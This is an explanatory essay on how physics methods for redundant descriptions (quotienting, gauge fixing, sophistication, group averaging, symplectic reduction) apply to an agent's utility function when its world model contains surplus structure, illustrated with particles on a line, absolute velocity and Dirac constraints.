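# Quotienting, gauge fixing and sophistication as ways to handle surplus structure in utility functions

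## Redundant descriptions and three ways to value them

A utility function assigns each possible state or history of the world a number for how much an agent values it. Decision theorists use utility functions to represent goals, with the agent picking the action that has the highest expected utility. The function's inputs come from the agent's world model, which describes its environment as a set of possible states, with rules for how they change and what the agent observes. If a world model contains two descriptions of the same situation, the utility function may give them different numbers, and then the situation itself has no single value to the agent.

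Some physical theories describe the same situation in many ways. Physicists mainly handle this redundancy by treating each set of equivalent descriptions as a single object (quotienting), picking one description from each set (gauge fixing), or keeping all the descriptions and counting them as the same (sophistication). Most of this work concerns physical quantities rather than value, but a utility is also a quantity that depends on a state, so the same methods apply to it.

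De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent in a corridor of four squares. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 on the rightmost square and 0 elsewhere. De Blanc has to number the squares to write the model down, and the numbering is redundant because any other numbering would describe the same corridor. The two middle squares look alike to the agent, but they are different situations because a single step right reaches the goal from only one of them. De Blanc asked what becomes of a utility function when the agent replaces its model, but redundancy can also cause trouble within a single model. A careful programmer might avoid it in a model written by hand. However, *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that an AI agent learns its world model during training,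 so no engineer decides how many descriptions each situation gets.

### Surplus structure

The usual name for the redundant part, "surplus structure", comes from Redhead's *Symmetry in Intertheory Relations* (1975). Redhead described a physical theory as embedded in a larger mathematical structure, and used the phrase for whatever belongs to the larger structure but not to the theory. *Gauge Symmetries, Symmetry Breaking, and Gauge-Invariant Approaches* (Berghofer, François and colleagues, 2021) quotes the physicist Eugene Wigner's example of adding a ghost's location to the equations of physics, which would then have to stay the same wherever the ghost went.

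Redhead did not think the line between theory and surplus was fixed. Some nineteenth-century physicists regarded molecules as mere symbols until the explanation of Brownian motion gave reason to think they were real. Redhead's definition also doesn't mention symmetry. Later philosophers such as Fletcher apply the term "surplus structure" to any supposed feature of the world that varies under the symmetries of a theory. On a still looser reading, surplus structure exists wherever one state has several mathematical representations. Berghofer and colleagues object that ordinary coordinates would then count as surplus, and they would like a narrower definition. The loose reading is the useful one for utilities, because a utility function can assign a separate value to each representation of a state.

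### Two particles on a line

Suppose a world model describes two particles on a line by their positions, (x1, x2), and the line has no real origin. Adding the same number to both positions then changes the description but not the situation. This is called a redundancy transformation or, in physics, a gauge transformation. Redhead connected this symmetry under displacement with the fact that nobody can observe absolute position. Whether that fact is enough to make the shift redundant is a question for physics and philosophy. Here we assume that the shift is redundant.

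The shifts form a group, which means that doing nothing counts as a shift, one shift followed by another is also a shift, and every shift has a shift that undoes it. The notation g·x stands for the result of applying a transformation g to a description x. The orbit of x is the set of all descriptions that the group can reach from x. The orbit of (3, 7) contains every pair whose second number exceeds the first by 4, such as (0, 4), (−10, −6) and (103, 107). On a graph of x1 against x2, the orbits are parallel diagonal lines.

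A function is invariant if it is constant on each orbit. The separation d = x2 − x1 is invariant, but the position x1 is not. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues, 2020) applies the same definitions to a standard control problem, balancing a pole on a cart, where mirror-image states and actions earn equal rewards. The same mathematics applies even though a pole leaning left and a pole leaning right are different situations, not two descriptions of one.

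Each point in the quotient is a whole orbit. In the example, each orbit has its own value of d, so the quotient is a line with d as its coordinate. Gomes (2024), in *Representational conventions and invariant structure*, does the same for N particles in three-dimensional space. The differences between successive positions describe the system completely, using 3(N − 1) numbers instead of 3N.

Now let the agent's utility be U = x1, so that it wants the first particle as far to the right as possible. U is 3 at (3, 7) and 103 at (103, 107), though both pairs describe the same situation. U takes every real value on every orbit. The quotient keeps only d = 4, which doesn't determine x1, so U has no value there.

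U defines a function on the quotient exactly when U(g·x) = U(x) for every transformation g and every description x. Any function V of orbits gives x and g·x the same value because they share an orbit. Conversely, if U is invariant, we can define V(orbit of x) = U(x), since every member of the orbit has the same utility. *Generalized Reduction to the Isotropy for Flexible Equivariant Neural Fields* (2026) states the rule for any equivalence relation and adds that V is unique. *Categorical semantics of compositional reinforcement learning* (2022) gives a version for whole decision problems. It constructs a quotient of a Markov decision process (a model with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards) and proves that every invariant map out of the process factors through the quotient in exactly one way.

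This criterion tests a utility but does not repair one that fails. The test is often easy, because one pair of equivalent descriptions with different values is enough to fail it. A smooth utility of two positions passes only if ∂U/∂x1 + ∂U/∂x2 = 0 everywhere, so U = x1 fails because the sum is 1. Choosing the right inputs can also guarantee a pass. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a human evaluator who counts how often each type of state and action occurs in an AI system's behaviour and treats rotations and reflections of a square as the same type. Any value that depends only on those counts is invariant under those rotations and reflections.

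Repair is harder, because it has to supply something that the original utility lacks.

### Valuing one description from each orbit

Gauge fixing, the most direct repair, uses a rule to choose one representative description from each orbit and values the situation by the utility of that representative. The map from orbits to representatives is called a section. Gomes requires that every orbit contain a description that satisfies the rule, and that no orbit contain more than one. The rule x2 − x1 = 4 breaks the first requirement because it excludes every situation with a different separation. The rule x1·x2 = 0 breaks the second because (0, 4) and (−4, 0) are in the same orbit and both satisfy it.

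Many rules meet both conditions. The table lists the representatives of (3, 7) and a second configuration, (0, 1), under four of these rules, with the value of U = x1 at each.

| Gauge condition | (3, 7) becomes | U | (0, 1) becomes | U | The agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = 0 | (−4, 0) | −4 | (−1, 0) | −1 | (0, 1) |
| midpoint at 0 | (−2, 2) | −2 | (−½, ½) | −½ | (0, 1) |
| 2·x1 = x2 | (4, 8) | +4 | (1, 2) | +1 | (3, 7) |
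| x1 = 0 | (0, 4) | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | neither |

So the agent ranks the same pair of configurations in opposite orders under two legitimate gauges, and is indifferent between all configurations under a third. More generally, for any function f, the condition x1 = f(x2 − x1) picks exactly one description from each orbit, and in that gauge U equals f(d). The choice of gauge can therefore turn U = x1 into any utility function of the separation.

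Berghofer and colleagues note that physicists choose gauges on pragmatic grounds, and convenience in a calculation is a poor reason to value one thing over another. This applies even to gauges that seem natural, such as the midpoint, which is the centre of mass of two equal particles and a standard choice in mechanics, whereas 2·x1 = x2 looks contrived. A few philosophers have proposed that each orbit contains "one true gauge", a single description that is the real one. Berghofer and François (2024), in *Dressing vs. Fixing*, reject the idea, arguing that no experiment could identify it even in principle.

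A better reply starts from Gomes's relational reading of gauge-fixed quantities. In the gauge x2 = 0, the number x1 is the position of the first particle relative to the second. This quantity is invariant, and an agent could sensibly care about it. If the agent's designer had it in mind, the gauge x2 = 0 recovers what the designer meant. But the information about which relation matters then comes from the designer, not from U = x1.

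Physicists can use gauge fixing safely because they mostly use it for another purpose, to make a calculation possible, and they then have to check that the result would have been the same in any other gauge. Berghofer and François write that gauge fixing does not remove the gauge-variant information, "it merely hides it". For an invariant utility the check always succeeds, because the representative lies in the same orbit as the original description and so has the same utility. For example, if an agent wants the particles close together and has the utility U = −(x2 − x1)², every gauge in the table gives (3, 7) the value −16.

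### Keeping the positions

In *Sophistication about Symmetries*, the philosopher of physics Dewar (2017) contrasts two ways to remove surplus structure from a theory. Reduction replaces the theory with one that deals only in invariant quantities, so each class of equivalent models becomes a single model. Sophistication keeps all the models but changes what counts as their structure, so that equivalent models become isomorphic, meaning that their parts can be matched one to one in a way that preserves all of that structure.

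Dewar's simplest case is a world that contains only gloves, each left-handed or right-handed, described by a theory that stays the same if one swaps "left" and "right" throughout. A reduced theory mentions only which gloves match. The sophisticated theory keeps two classes of gloves but drops any fact about which class is the left-handed one. In a world of three matching gloves, "there is a left-handed glove" is true if their class is named "left" and false if it is named "right", while "these two gloves match" is true either way. Dewar calls sentences that are not invariant under the symmetry "defective".

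Dewar treats the electric potential in a similar way, letting it take values on a line that has distances and a direction but no zero. The particles can have positions on such a line too. Then x1 is a point on the line, not a number, though x2 − x1 is still a number. The agent keeps its positions, but U = x1 is no longer a utility function because it does not assign numbers. The only utilities left are functions of d.

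For this example, sophistication admits exactly the same utilities as the quotient, and neither repairs U = x1. Unlike the quotient, though, sophistication keeps positions in the agent's model. Dewar argues that reduced theories often have to assume things that the original theory explains. With three particles, the separation from first to third must equal the sum of the other two separations. Positions guarantee this, but a model that contains only the three separations needs a separate law to ensure it. Without that law, the domain of a utility function could include the impossible triple 1, 1 and 5.

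Gomes describes a practical problem with sophistication. Two descriptions represent the same situation if some transformation takes one to the other, but sophistication provides no way to find out whether such a transformation exists. For two particles, we can compare the values of d. General relativity has no such shortcut, and we cannot try every transformation in turn. Gomes proposes supplementing sophistication with conventions for representing each situation, often gauge fixings. Philosophers still disagree about what sophistication is and how it differs from reduction, as the title of *We Have Never Been Sophisticated* (2025) suggests.

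### Averaging over the orbit

A further method of repair, common in mathematics and machine learning, avoids choosing a representative. Group averaging replaces U by its mean over all the transformed versions of a description. For a finite group G with |G| members, the formula is

Ū(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ U(g·x), with the sum running over every g in G.

Mathematicians call this operation the Reynolds operator. Van der Pol and colleagues apply a version of it to the weights of neural networks. They prove that the result is always symmetric and that averaging leaves anything already symmetric unchanged. Both properties carry over to utilities.

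Suppose the two particles are identical, so that (3, 7) and (7, 3) describe the same situation, and ignore shifts for now. The group then has two members, "do nothing" and "swap". The utility function U = x1 assigns 3 to (3, 7) and 7 to (7, 3), and averaging over the group assigns 5 to both. Gauge fixing assigns both descriptions 3 under the rule "list the smaller position first" and 7 under the opposite rule. *Discrete Moving Frames, Semi-Algebraic Invariants and the Graph Canonization Problem* (2026) draws the same contrast more generally, between averaging a function over a finite group and evaluating it at a canonical representative of each orbit.

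One argument for preferring the average Ū is that it can be the invariant function closest to U in mean square. This follows from a result in *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (2026) that averaging is an orthogonal projection, under mild conditions, if the probability distribution over inputs is itself invariant. Closeness is a sensible aim for a model that predicts a quantity known to be symmetric, since averaging can then only reduce its expected error. It is less clearly the right aim for values, where there may be no correct symmetric answer to approximate. The average may also express no preferences. For example, U = x1 − x2 averages to zero everywhere under the swap, which leaves the agent indifferent between all outcomes.

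Averaging is not possible in the original example, where the transformations are shifts. There are infinitely many shifts, so the sum must become an integral, which requires a uniform weighting of the group that adds up to 1. *Simplifying measurement uncertainty with quantum symmetries* (2019) notes that such a weighting exists only for compact groups, which include the finite groups and the rotations of a circle but not the shifts of a line. Restricting the integral to a finite range does not help. The average of x1 + a over shifts a between −L and L is x1, which is still not invariant. Over shifts between 0 and L, the average is x1 + L/2, which grows without limit as L does.

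If the particles were on a circle with a circumference of 12 units, the group would be compact and the average would exist. With x1 running from 0 to 12, the average would be 6 for every configuration, so the agent would again be indifferent.

### Redundancy in the utility function itself

The redundancy so far has been in the states, but utility functions have their own. An agent that maximises expected utility makes the same choices with U as with 2U + 5, or with any other positive multiple of U plus a constant. These transformations change the utility function but not the states.

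The two redundancies are easy to confuse, as U = x1 shows. Shifting a configuration by a changes its utility from x1 to x1 + a. This would be the harmless addition of a constant if all configurations had to shift together. For example, the utility of (3, 7) is 3 higher than that of (0, 1), and it still is after both shift by 10. But if each description is redundant on its own, we can shift one configuration and not the other. If we rewrite only (0, 1), as (10, 11), its utility becomes 7 higher than that of (3, 7).

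This confusion cannot arise with a finite group. If swapping the particles added a constant c to the utility, swapping them twice would add 2c. Two swaps restore the original description, so c must be 0. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) proves a more general result for classifiers, whose output scores for a given input can all rise by the same amount without effect. If a finite group changes the scores only by such additions, some equivalent set of scores is exactly symmetric. The argument does not apply to shifts of a line, because repeating a shift never restores the original position, and no constant added to x1 will make it invariant.

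Whether averaging makes sense also depends on how much redundancy the utility function has. It makes sense for an agent that maximises expected utility, because averaging 2U + 5 gives 2Ū + 5, which leads to the same choices as Ū. But some utility functions represent only a ranking. Any increasing function of U then serves equally well, yet averaging it can change which option the agent prefers. In the identical-particle example, averaging U = x1 gives 5 for (0, 10) and 4 for (4, 4), so the agent prefers the first. The square root of x1 ranks all the original descriptions in the same order, but its averages are about 1.6 and 2, so the agent prefers the second.

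## From absolute velocity to Galilean spacetime: deciding what is redundant, 1687 to today

In the example of two particles on a line, we assumed that the shifts were redundant. The case that physicists and philosophers have argued about longest is absolute velocity, the speed and direction of a body's motion through space itself. Isaac Newton treated it as real in 1687. The usual view today is that it was surplus even in Newton's theory.

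### Newton's absolute space

In *The Principia* (1687, translated 1999), Newton described an absolute space that exists "without reference to anything external" and never moves. A body is truly at rest if it stays in the same part of that space. In Newton's example, a sailor walks east at 1 unit of speed on a ship that sails west at 10, over a part of the earth that moves east at 10,010. Relative to the earth, the sailor moves west at 9, but the sailor's true motion is east at 10,001.

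Newton admitted that the parts of absolute space "make no impression on the senses", and one of his own results makes the difficulty worse. According to Corollary V to the laws of motion, in an older translation of the same book, *The Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy* (1846), bodies in a given space move among themselves in the same way whether that space is at rest or moves uniformly in a straight line. The proof is that collisions depend on the differences between the bodies' velocities, which a common motion doesn't change. Newton added that experience on ships confirms this. Adding the same constant velocity to everything is now called a boost. Wörner notes in *Identifying Primitive Individuals* (2024) that if Newton's laws were complete, every measurement would come out the same whether the whole universe were at rest or drifting towards Alpha Centauri at 1,000 miles per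 hour.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz attacked absolute space in letters of 1715 and 1716 to Samuel Clarke, who defended Newton. Leibniz argued that if space were real, God could have put all the same bodies in the same arrangement somewhere else in it, and would have had no reason to prefer one place to the other. He also considered a universe that moves as a whole in a straight line. In both cases he concluded that the two supposed possibilities were the same, because there would be no discernible difference between them.

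Newton's best evidence for absolute space came from rotation. When a bucket of water hanging from a twisted cord is released, the bucket spins at first but the water does not. Their relative motion is then at its greatest, yet the water's surface is flat. Later the water turns with the bucket, and its surface is concave even though there is no relative motion between them. The shape of the surface therefore does not depend on how the water moves relative to the bucket. Newton also imagined two balls joined by a cord in otherwise empty space, where the tension in the cord would show whether they were revolving.

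The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Views on Space, Time, and Motion* explains that people who rejected the reality of space did not necessarily deny that each body has a true state of motion. They hoped to define that state through relative motions or their causes. But according to *The Epistemology of Equivalence* (Ehrenfels, 2025), Leibniz and other relationalists, who held that only the relations between bodies are real, could not turn this view into a theory that matched Newton's predictions. Newton's bucket experiment seemed to require more than relative distances.

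### Newtonian and Galilean spacetime

The solution came much later, when physicists began to treat space and time as a single four-dimensional spacetime. Bradley and Weatherall, in *We Have Never Been Sophisticated*, give Newtonian spacetime four structures. The first two measure the time between events and the distance between simultaneous events. The third, the connection, determines which paths through spacetime are straight. The fourth, a standard of rest, determines whether two events at different times happen in the same place.

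Galilean spacetime has the first three structures but no standard of rest. We can say whether a body is now where it was a minute ago only relative to something else we choose to measure from. Any body that moves uniformly follows a straight path through spacetime, and no uniform velocity counts as zero.

Acceleration survives this change. If a particle on a line has position x(t), a boost by v turns it into x(t) + vt. The particle's velocity rises by v, but its acceleration, the second derivative of its position, stays the same because the second derivative of vt is zero. In spacetime terms, Jacobs (2022) writes in *Invariance, Intrinsicality and Perspicuity*, a boost changes the standard of rest but not the connection. The connection determines which paths through spacetime are straight, so we can define acceleration as departure from a straight path without mentioning rest. The water in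 Newton's bucket climbs the sides because it is rotating, and rotation is still well defined in Galilean spacetime.

According to Newton's Corollary VI, if forces accelerate all bodies equally and in the same direction, the bodies keep moving relative to one another as if those forces did not exist. A shared acceleration in a straight line is therefore as hard to detect from inside the system as a shared velocity, although it is still real in Galilean spacetime. The corollary does not cover rotation, because the parts of a rotating body accelerate in different directions.

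### A utility that prizes rest

None of these sources discusses utilities, but a small example shows how boost invariance constrains them. Let u be the absolute velocity of a particle on a line, and let an agent have the utility U = −u², which is highest when the particle is at rest. A boost changes u to u + v, so a utility f that depends only on the particle's velocity is invariant if f(u + v) = f(u) for every u and v. Choosing v = −u gives f(u) = f(0), so f must be constant. U is therefore not invariant, and an agent whose utility is an invariant function of this velocity alone must be indifferent to it.

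With two particles, the same step gives f(u1, u2) = f(0, u2 − u1), so the invariant functions of the two velocities are exactly the functions of relative velocity. An agent with the utility −(u2 − u1)² could therefore want the sailor to stand still on the deck. It could also assign lower utility to greater acceleration, for instance because it wants a passenger to have a smooth ride, and that utility would be invariant even for a single body.

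The problem is worse for U = −u² than it was for U = x1. Shifting all configurations together preserved the preferences of an agent with U = x1, but boosting all velocities together can reverse the preferences of an agent with U = −u², who prefers rest. This agent prefers a velocity of 0 to one of 3, but if we boost both by −3, they become −3 and 0, and the agent prefers the second.

Such a utility could still affect what the agent does. Suppose the agent can change the particle's velocity by any amount w, and its estimate of the particle's absolute velocity has mean m. Its expected utility is −(m + w)² minus the variance of the estimate, so its best choice is w = −m. The agent can observe how the particle moves relative to other things, but not how fast everything is moving together. Its choice would therefore depend on an estimate that no evidence could correct. Some moral theories about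 infinite worlds also depend on a choice of rest frame.

### Tests for redundancy

John Earman proposed in *World Enough and Space-Time* (1989) that every dynamical symmetry of a theory should be a spacetime symmetry, and that every spacetime symmetry should be a dynamical one. A dynamical symmetry takes histories allowed by the theory's laws to other allowed histories, and a spacetime symmetry preserves the structure of spacetime. Newtonian spacetime violates the first principle because boosts preserve the laws but change the standard of rest. Galilean spacetime has no standard of rest, so boosts preserve its structure as well as the laws.

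The second principle guards against removing too much structure. In *Symmetry and Equivalence*, Belot (2013) imagines someone whose theory has a particle bouncing back and forth about the origin, but who denies that any point of space is special. The theory needs a special point because its law uses one.

Earman defended the first principle with Occam's razor: a theory that violates it has more structure than its laws require. In *Symmetry as an Epistemic Notion (Twice Over)*, Dasgupta (2016) argues that this defence is insufficient. Being able to write the laws without mentioning a feature is no evidence that the feature is unreal. Absolute velocity also has an explanatory role in Newton's theory, since a body's earlier absolute velocity helps to explain its later one. If we could see absolute velocity, we would believe in it even if the laws did not need it. Dasgupta therefore adds that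 we cannot detect absolute velocity, because it varies under the symmetries of the laws, and that we should not believe in structure we cannot detect. He argues that this works only if the definition of a symmetry refers to what we can observe.

Both halves of this argument have critics. Luc (2023), in *The Unmeasurability of Absolute Velocities*, describes a dispute over whether absolute velocity is unmeasurable. Middleton and Murgueitio Ramírez hold the unorthodox view that the usual argument defines measurement too narrowly, and that absolute velocity could count as measurable under a weaker definition. Wörner objects to the other half, the inference from "undetectable" to "unreal". If someone had swapped the ring in your hand for a perfect duplicate, no instrument could detect the difference, but you can still know that the ring you are holding is the one you wore yesterday. It is much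 less clear that anyone could similarly know that the universe is at rest. Wörner's distinction matters for values because people often care about a particular ring and would not accept a duplicate.

Belot's objection concerns the definition of a symmetry. Suppose that any map from solutions of a theory's equations to solutions counts as a symmetry, and that two solutions are physically equivalent whenever a symmetry connects them. For any two solutions, the map that swaps them and leaves all the others where they are takes solutions to solutions, so the two are equivalent. All the theory's solutions are therefore equivalent, and the theory cannot be used to distinguish one system from another. Belot calls this definition of symmetry the "Fruitless Definition". Requiring the maps to be smooth hardly helps. For three bodies under Newtonian gravity, the solutions form an 18-dimensional space,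 and smooth maps can still carry any solution to any other.

Mathematicians have narrower definitions. A "classical" symmetry must come from a smooth transformation of the variables in the equations, such as time and position. Belot shows that this definition is still too broad. A mass on a spring moves according to q = A cos t + B sin t, and some classical symmetries can change A and B to any values, turning a motionless mass into an oscillating one. A "Hamiltonian" symmetry must preserve the system's energy as a function of its state. This rules out the change from rest to oscillation, but it also rules out boosts, because they change kinetic energy.

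We can try these definitions on two utilities. The first, U = −u² for a free particle, is highest when the particle is at absolute rest. The second, U = A² + B² for the mass on a spring, is higher the wider the mass swings. A clock's owner might have good reason to want wider swings.

| Transformations that count as symmetries | Is U = −u² invariant? | Is U = A² + B² invariant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any map from solutions to solutions | no | no |
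| Classical symmetries | no | no |
| Hamiltonian symmetries | yes | yes |
| Symmetries that also preserve what we can observe | no | yes |

The first two definitions are too broad and remove a real value along with the empty one. The Hamiltonian definition is too narrow to remove the preference for absolute rest, because each utility depends only on its system's energy, so any transformation that preserves the energy also preserves the utility. Only the last definition gives the right answer in both cases, but it requires information about observation that the equations do not contain.

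Under the classical definition, even relative velocity can count as redundant. If two particles do not interact, we can boost one of them alone and the result still obeys the laws. A utility that depended on whether the particles were drifting apart would not be invariant under that boost.

Belot was cautiously pessimistic that any formal definition of symmetry would match physical equivalence. More recently, Murgueitio Ramírez (2026), in *Implicit and Formal Symmetries*, proposed that physicists use the word "symmetry" for two things. One is an invertible map from solutions to solutions, and the other concerns how the same equation can describe a system in many frames.

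### Whether to identify at once or wait for a better theory

When a symmetry makes no observable difference, interpretationalists hold that we may immediately treat the descriptions it connects as equivalent. Motivationalists hold that the symmetry only gives us a reason to look for a better theory that explains what the descriptions have in common, and that we should wait until we have that theory before treating them as equivalent.

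Wayne Myrvold gives the boldest argument for interpretationalism that Ehrenfels discusses. On his view, to describe the structure of spacetime is to summarise how bodies move. A standard of rest that plays no part in their motion has no physical meaning, so two descriptions related by a boost do not differ physically. A milder version, which Ehrenfels takes from a different article by Luc, treats the descriptions as equivalent by default but allows later failures to overturn this. Luc points out that treating the descriptions as different is also a commitment, and that motivationalists have not shown it to be the more cautious one.

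Interpretationalists can add that a replacement is easy to construct. Jacobs describes a method due to David Wallace that starts with any coordinate system and counts every boosted version of it as equally good. The resulting family is invariant under boosts by construction. Dewar's proposal to declare symmetric descriptions isomorphic is similar and has drawn similar criticism.

Motivationalists reply that a theory should tell us what the world is like. Ehrenfels argues that if we deny that absolute velocity is real but have nothing to put in its place, we have a black box that makes correct predictions and explains nothing. Earman called a similar approach a "cheap instrumentalist rip-off". Jacobs thinks that Wallace's family of coordinate systems does specify what is real, but only indirectly, since the individual coordinate systems are arbitrary. On Jacobs's stricter version of motivationalism,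 the mathematics should represent physical structure directly, as the connection does in Galilean spacetime.

The motivationalists' best evidence is historical. For centuries nobody knew how Newton's laws could hold in a world without absolute velocity, so it would have been premature to be confident that such an account existed. A later theory can also need structure that was previously discarded. Ehrenfels notes that Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory needed a standard of rest, although Newtonian mechanics does not.

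For a utility that assigns value to rest, the dispute no longer makes much difference, because Galilean spacetime satisfies both sides. It matters more when a replacement is hard to find. Newtonian gravity has a symmetry that multiplies all distances by λ, all masses by μ and all durations by τ, provided that λ³ = μτ². For example, if we leave distances alone, divide every mass by 4 and double every duration, a utility equal to the absolute length of someone's life would double, while one that counted a planet's orbits during that life would stay the same. Ehrenfels argues that the theory can be rewritten without absolute scale, but that it would have been hasty to assume so from the start. An agent that stopped caring about absolute duration as soon as it noticed the symmetry would have been relying on a theory it did not yet have.

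That is a reason for patience, but it does not justify the original utility function. Until there is a better theory, the agent can at least check which of its values depend on the suspect quantity and whether an invariant quantity would serve the same purpose.

### Removing rest without merging places

Galilean spacetime drops Newtonian spacetime's standard of rest but keeps all its points, each of which is a possible place and time for an event. Bradley and Weatherall call it "absurd" to go further and identify any points that a symmetry connects. The symmetries of Newtonian spacetime include shifting everything to a different place or time, so they connect every point to every other, and identifying connected points would leave only one. Galilean spacetime has even more symmetries, so removing the standard of rest first would not help.

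The two-particle example shows why a quotient works in one case but not the other. Each point (x1, x2) in that example stood for a whole configuration, so merging points preserved the separation d. If we apply the same shifts to the line on which the particles sit, all of its positions merge into one and d has no meaning. Bradley and Weatherall draw the same contrast with phase space, the space of a system's possible states, where each point stands for an entire state and there can be good reasons to merge equivalent ones.

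An agent with the utility −(u2 − u1)² can therefore give up the standard of rest without affecting its utility, which depends only on relative velocity. If its designer merged the points of spacetime instead, relative velocity would disappear along with distance and duration. To apply a quotient safely, the designer has to know whether the points being merged represent whole situations or places within a single situation.

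## Quotienting the space of states, from Dirac's constraints in 1950 onward

Merging points is safest when each point stands for a whole situation, as in phase space, where a point gives the position and momentum of every part of a system at one moment. These numbers usually determine everything the system will do next, but not if some of the variables are redundant. In *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics*, Dirac (1950) worked out how to find the part of the motion that such a theory leaves undetermined.

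### Constraints and gauge orbits

Dirac started from the Lagrangian, a function L of positions and velocities that yields the equations of motion. Each position has a momentum, the derivative of L with respect to the corresponding velocity. In ordinary mechanics we can recover the velocities from the momenta. Dirac studied theories in which this is impossible, because the positions and momenta satisfy some equation whatever the velocities are. Physicists now call such an equation a constraint, although according to nLab's *constrained mechanics* the word does not appear in Dirac's 1950 paper.

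The two particles on a line provide an example. Rovelli (2013), in *Why Gauge?*, gives a Lagrangian for particles whose absolute positions are redundant. For two particles it is

L = ½(ẋ2 − ẋ1)²,

where a dot means a rate of change. The momenta are p1 = −(ẋ2 − ẋ1) and p2 = ẋ2 − ẋ1, so p1 + p2 = 0 at all times. The energy is ½p2². Dirac's method adds the constraint to the energy with an unknown multiplier v, which gives H = ½p2² + v(p1 + p2). The equations of motion are then

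ẋ1 = v and ẋ2 = p2 + v,

with both momenta constant. Nothing in the theory determines v, which can be any function of time. The particles can therefore drift along the line together in any way at all, while their separation d = x2 − x1 changes at the constant rate p2.

This creates a new problem for an agent with the utility U = x1. Even if the agent settled on one description of the present and knew both positions and both momenta exactly, it could not use the theory to predict tomorrow's x1, so it could not compare two plans by the values of x1 they lead to. An agent that wants the particles close together can still plan, because the theory predicts d.

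In larger theories, only some constraints leave the motion partly undetermined. Dirac required every constraint to stay true over time, which can produce further constraints and fix some of the multipliers. To find the multipliers that remain free, Dirac used the Poisson bracket, which measures how fast one quantity changes when another generates the motion. For example, [x1, p1 + p2] = 1 because the total momentum generates shifts, which change x1, and [d, p1 + p2] = 0 because shifts do not change the separation d. A constraint is "first class" if its bracket with every constraint is zero wherever the constraints hold. Each first-class constraint in H contributes one arbitrary function of time.

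Dirac proved that the directions in which the motion is free fit together into surfaces, and remarked that one could treat a whole surface as the solution rather than a particular curve within it. The surfaces in the 1950 paper also contain the system's evolution in time, which Dirac also generated with a constraint. Without time evolution, they are what later physicists call gauge orbits. In the example, each orbit contains all the shifted versions of one state.

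According to *Léon Rosenfeld's general theory of constrained Hamiltonian dynamics* (2016), Rosenfeld established the main principles in 1930, two decades before Dirac and Peter Bergmann rediscovered them. One of these principles is still disputed. The philosopher Brian Pitts contends that a first-class constraint can generate a "bad physical change", while Bradley, in *Do First-Class Constraints Generate Gauge Transformations?*, defends the standard view that they generate only transformations between equivalent states. The answer affects which utility functions are acceptable, since each additional transformation we treat as redundant can only shrink the set of invariant functions.

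### The construction of Marsden and Weinstein

Marsden and Weinstein (1974), in *Reduction of symplectic manifolds with symmetry*, gave a general method for forming the quotient of a phase space and applied it to rigid bodies, fluid flow and general relativity. To be a phase space itself, the quotient needs a symplectic form, ω, as well as a set of states. ω takes two small displacements of a state and returns a number, and it is used to derive the equations of motion from an energy function. For one particle on a line, ω measures area in the plane of position and momentum.

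The construction starts with a group of transformations that preserve ω and a "moment map", which assigns to each state the values of the conserved quantities that generate the group. The conserved quantity is total momentum for shifts and angular momentum for rotations. We choose a value α and keep only the states in which the conserved quantities have that value. For the two particles, choosing α = 0 leaves the states that satisfy the constraint p1 + p2 = 0. We then merge any two remaining states connected by a transformation that leaves α unchanged.

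The last step gives the quotient its own symplectic form. To apply this form to two small displacements in the quotient, we choose corresponding displacements of the original states and apply ω to those. Any choice gives the same result, because ω is constant along each orbit and is zero when either displacement runs along the orbit. A utility has to pass much the same test, since it too must not change along an orbit. *From Symplectic to Poisson* (2022) notes in its proof that only one form satisfies this rule.

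In the example, the phase space has four dimensions. Imposing the constraint reduces these to three, and merging the shifted states reduces them to two, with coordinates d and p2. In general, the method removes two dimensions for each dimension of the group, as *Reduction theory for singular symplectic manifolds and singular forms on moduli spaces* (2022) notes.

Three conditions guarantee that the result is a smooth space:

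- α is a regular value. This means that the conserved quantities can vary independently near each state we keep, so the kept states form a smooth surface of the expected dimension.
- The action is free, so only the "do nothing" transformation leaves any state where it is.
- The action is proper. Roughly, an extreme transformation cannot bring a state back close to where it started.

Shifts of two particles satisfy all three conditions. No shift except zero leaves the particles in place, and a very large shift moves them very far away. The conditions also overlap, since Miyamoto (2019) notes in *Singular Symplectic Reduction* that 0 is automatically a regular value if the whole group acts freely.

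The method works whether or not the transformations are redundant. An engineer can treat all orientations of a spinning satellite as one state to simplify a calculation, even though the antenna's direction matters. The existence of a smooth quotient is therefore no evidence that an agent should value only what the quotient preserves.

### When the quotient is not smooth

Suppose the states form a plane and rotations about the origin are redundant. The orbits are the circles around the origin and the origin itself, so the quotient is the half-line of distances r ≥ 0. The action is not free, because every rotation leaves the origin in place. The half-line has an endpoint there, although the plane has no edge.

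Any function of r is an invariant utility, but a smooth invariant utility must have zero slope at the origin in every direction. A half turn takes (x, y) to (−x, −y), so an invariant utility must change in the same way whether we leave the origin to the left or to the right. If a smooth function rises to the right of a point with some slope, it falls to the left with the same slope, so the two changes can match only if the slope is zero. An agent with the utility r² that always moved in the direction of steepest increase would never leave the origin, which is the state it likes least. If every extra unit of distance is worth the same to the agent, its utility is U = r, which is invariant and continuous but not smooth, because its graph over the plane is a cone with a sharp point at the origin.

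Symmetric states like the origin are common. For example, three particles in a line stay in place when rotated about that line. Sjamaar and Lerman (1991), in *Stratified Symplectic Spaces and Reduction*, showed that when the action is not free and α = 0 is not a regular value, the Marsden–Weinstein quotient is a "stratified symplectic space", a union of smooth pieces called strata. *Some incarnations of Hamiltonian reduction in symplectic geometry and geometric representation theory* (2025) gives a modern version in which each stratum has a unique symplectic form.

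A particle moving in a plane with zero angular momentum is an example. Its position and momentum both lie along a single line through the centre, so we can record them as two numbers, s and t. Neither direction along the line is special, so (s, t) and (−s, −t) are the same state, and identifying them turns the plane of s and t into a cone. The tip of the cone, where the particle is at rest at the centre, is one piece, and the rest is a smooth two-dimensional piece. Sjamaar and Lerman proved that a system's motion never takes it from one piece to another. In this example, the reason is the same as for the utility. A smooth, rotationally symmetric potential energy is flat at the centre, so no force acts on a particle at rest there.

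Bates and Lerman, in *Proper group actions and symplectic stratified spaces*, extended the result to proper actions of groups that need not be compact. If the action is not proper, the quotient can be much worse.

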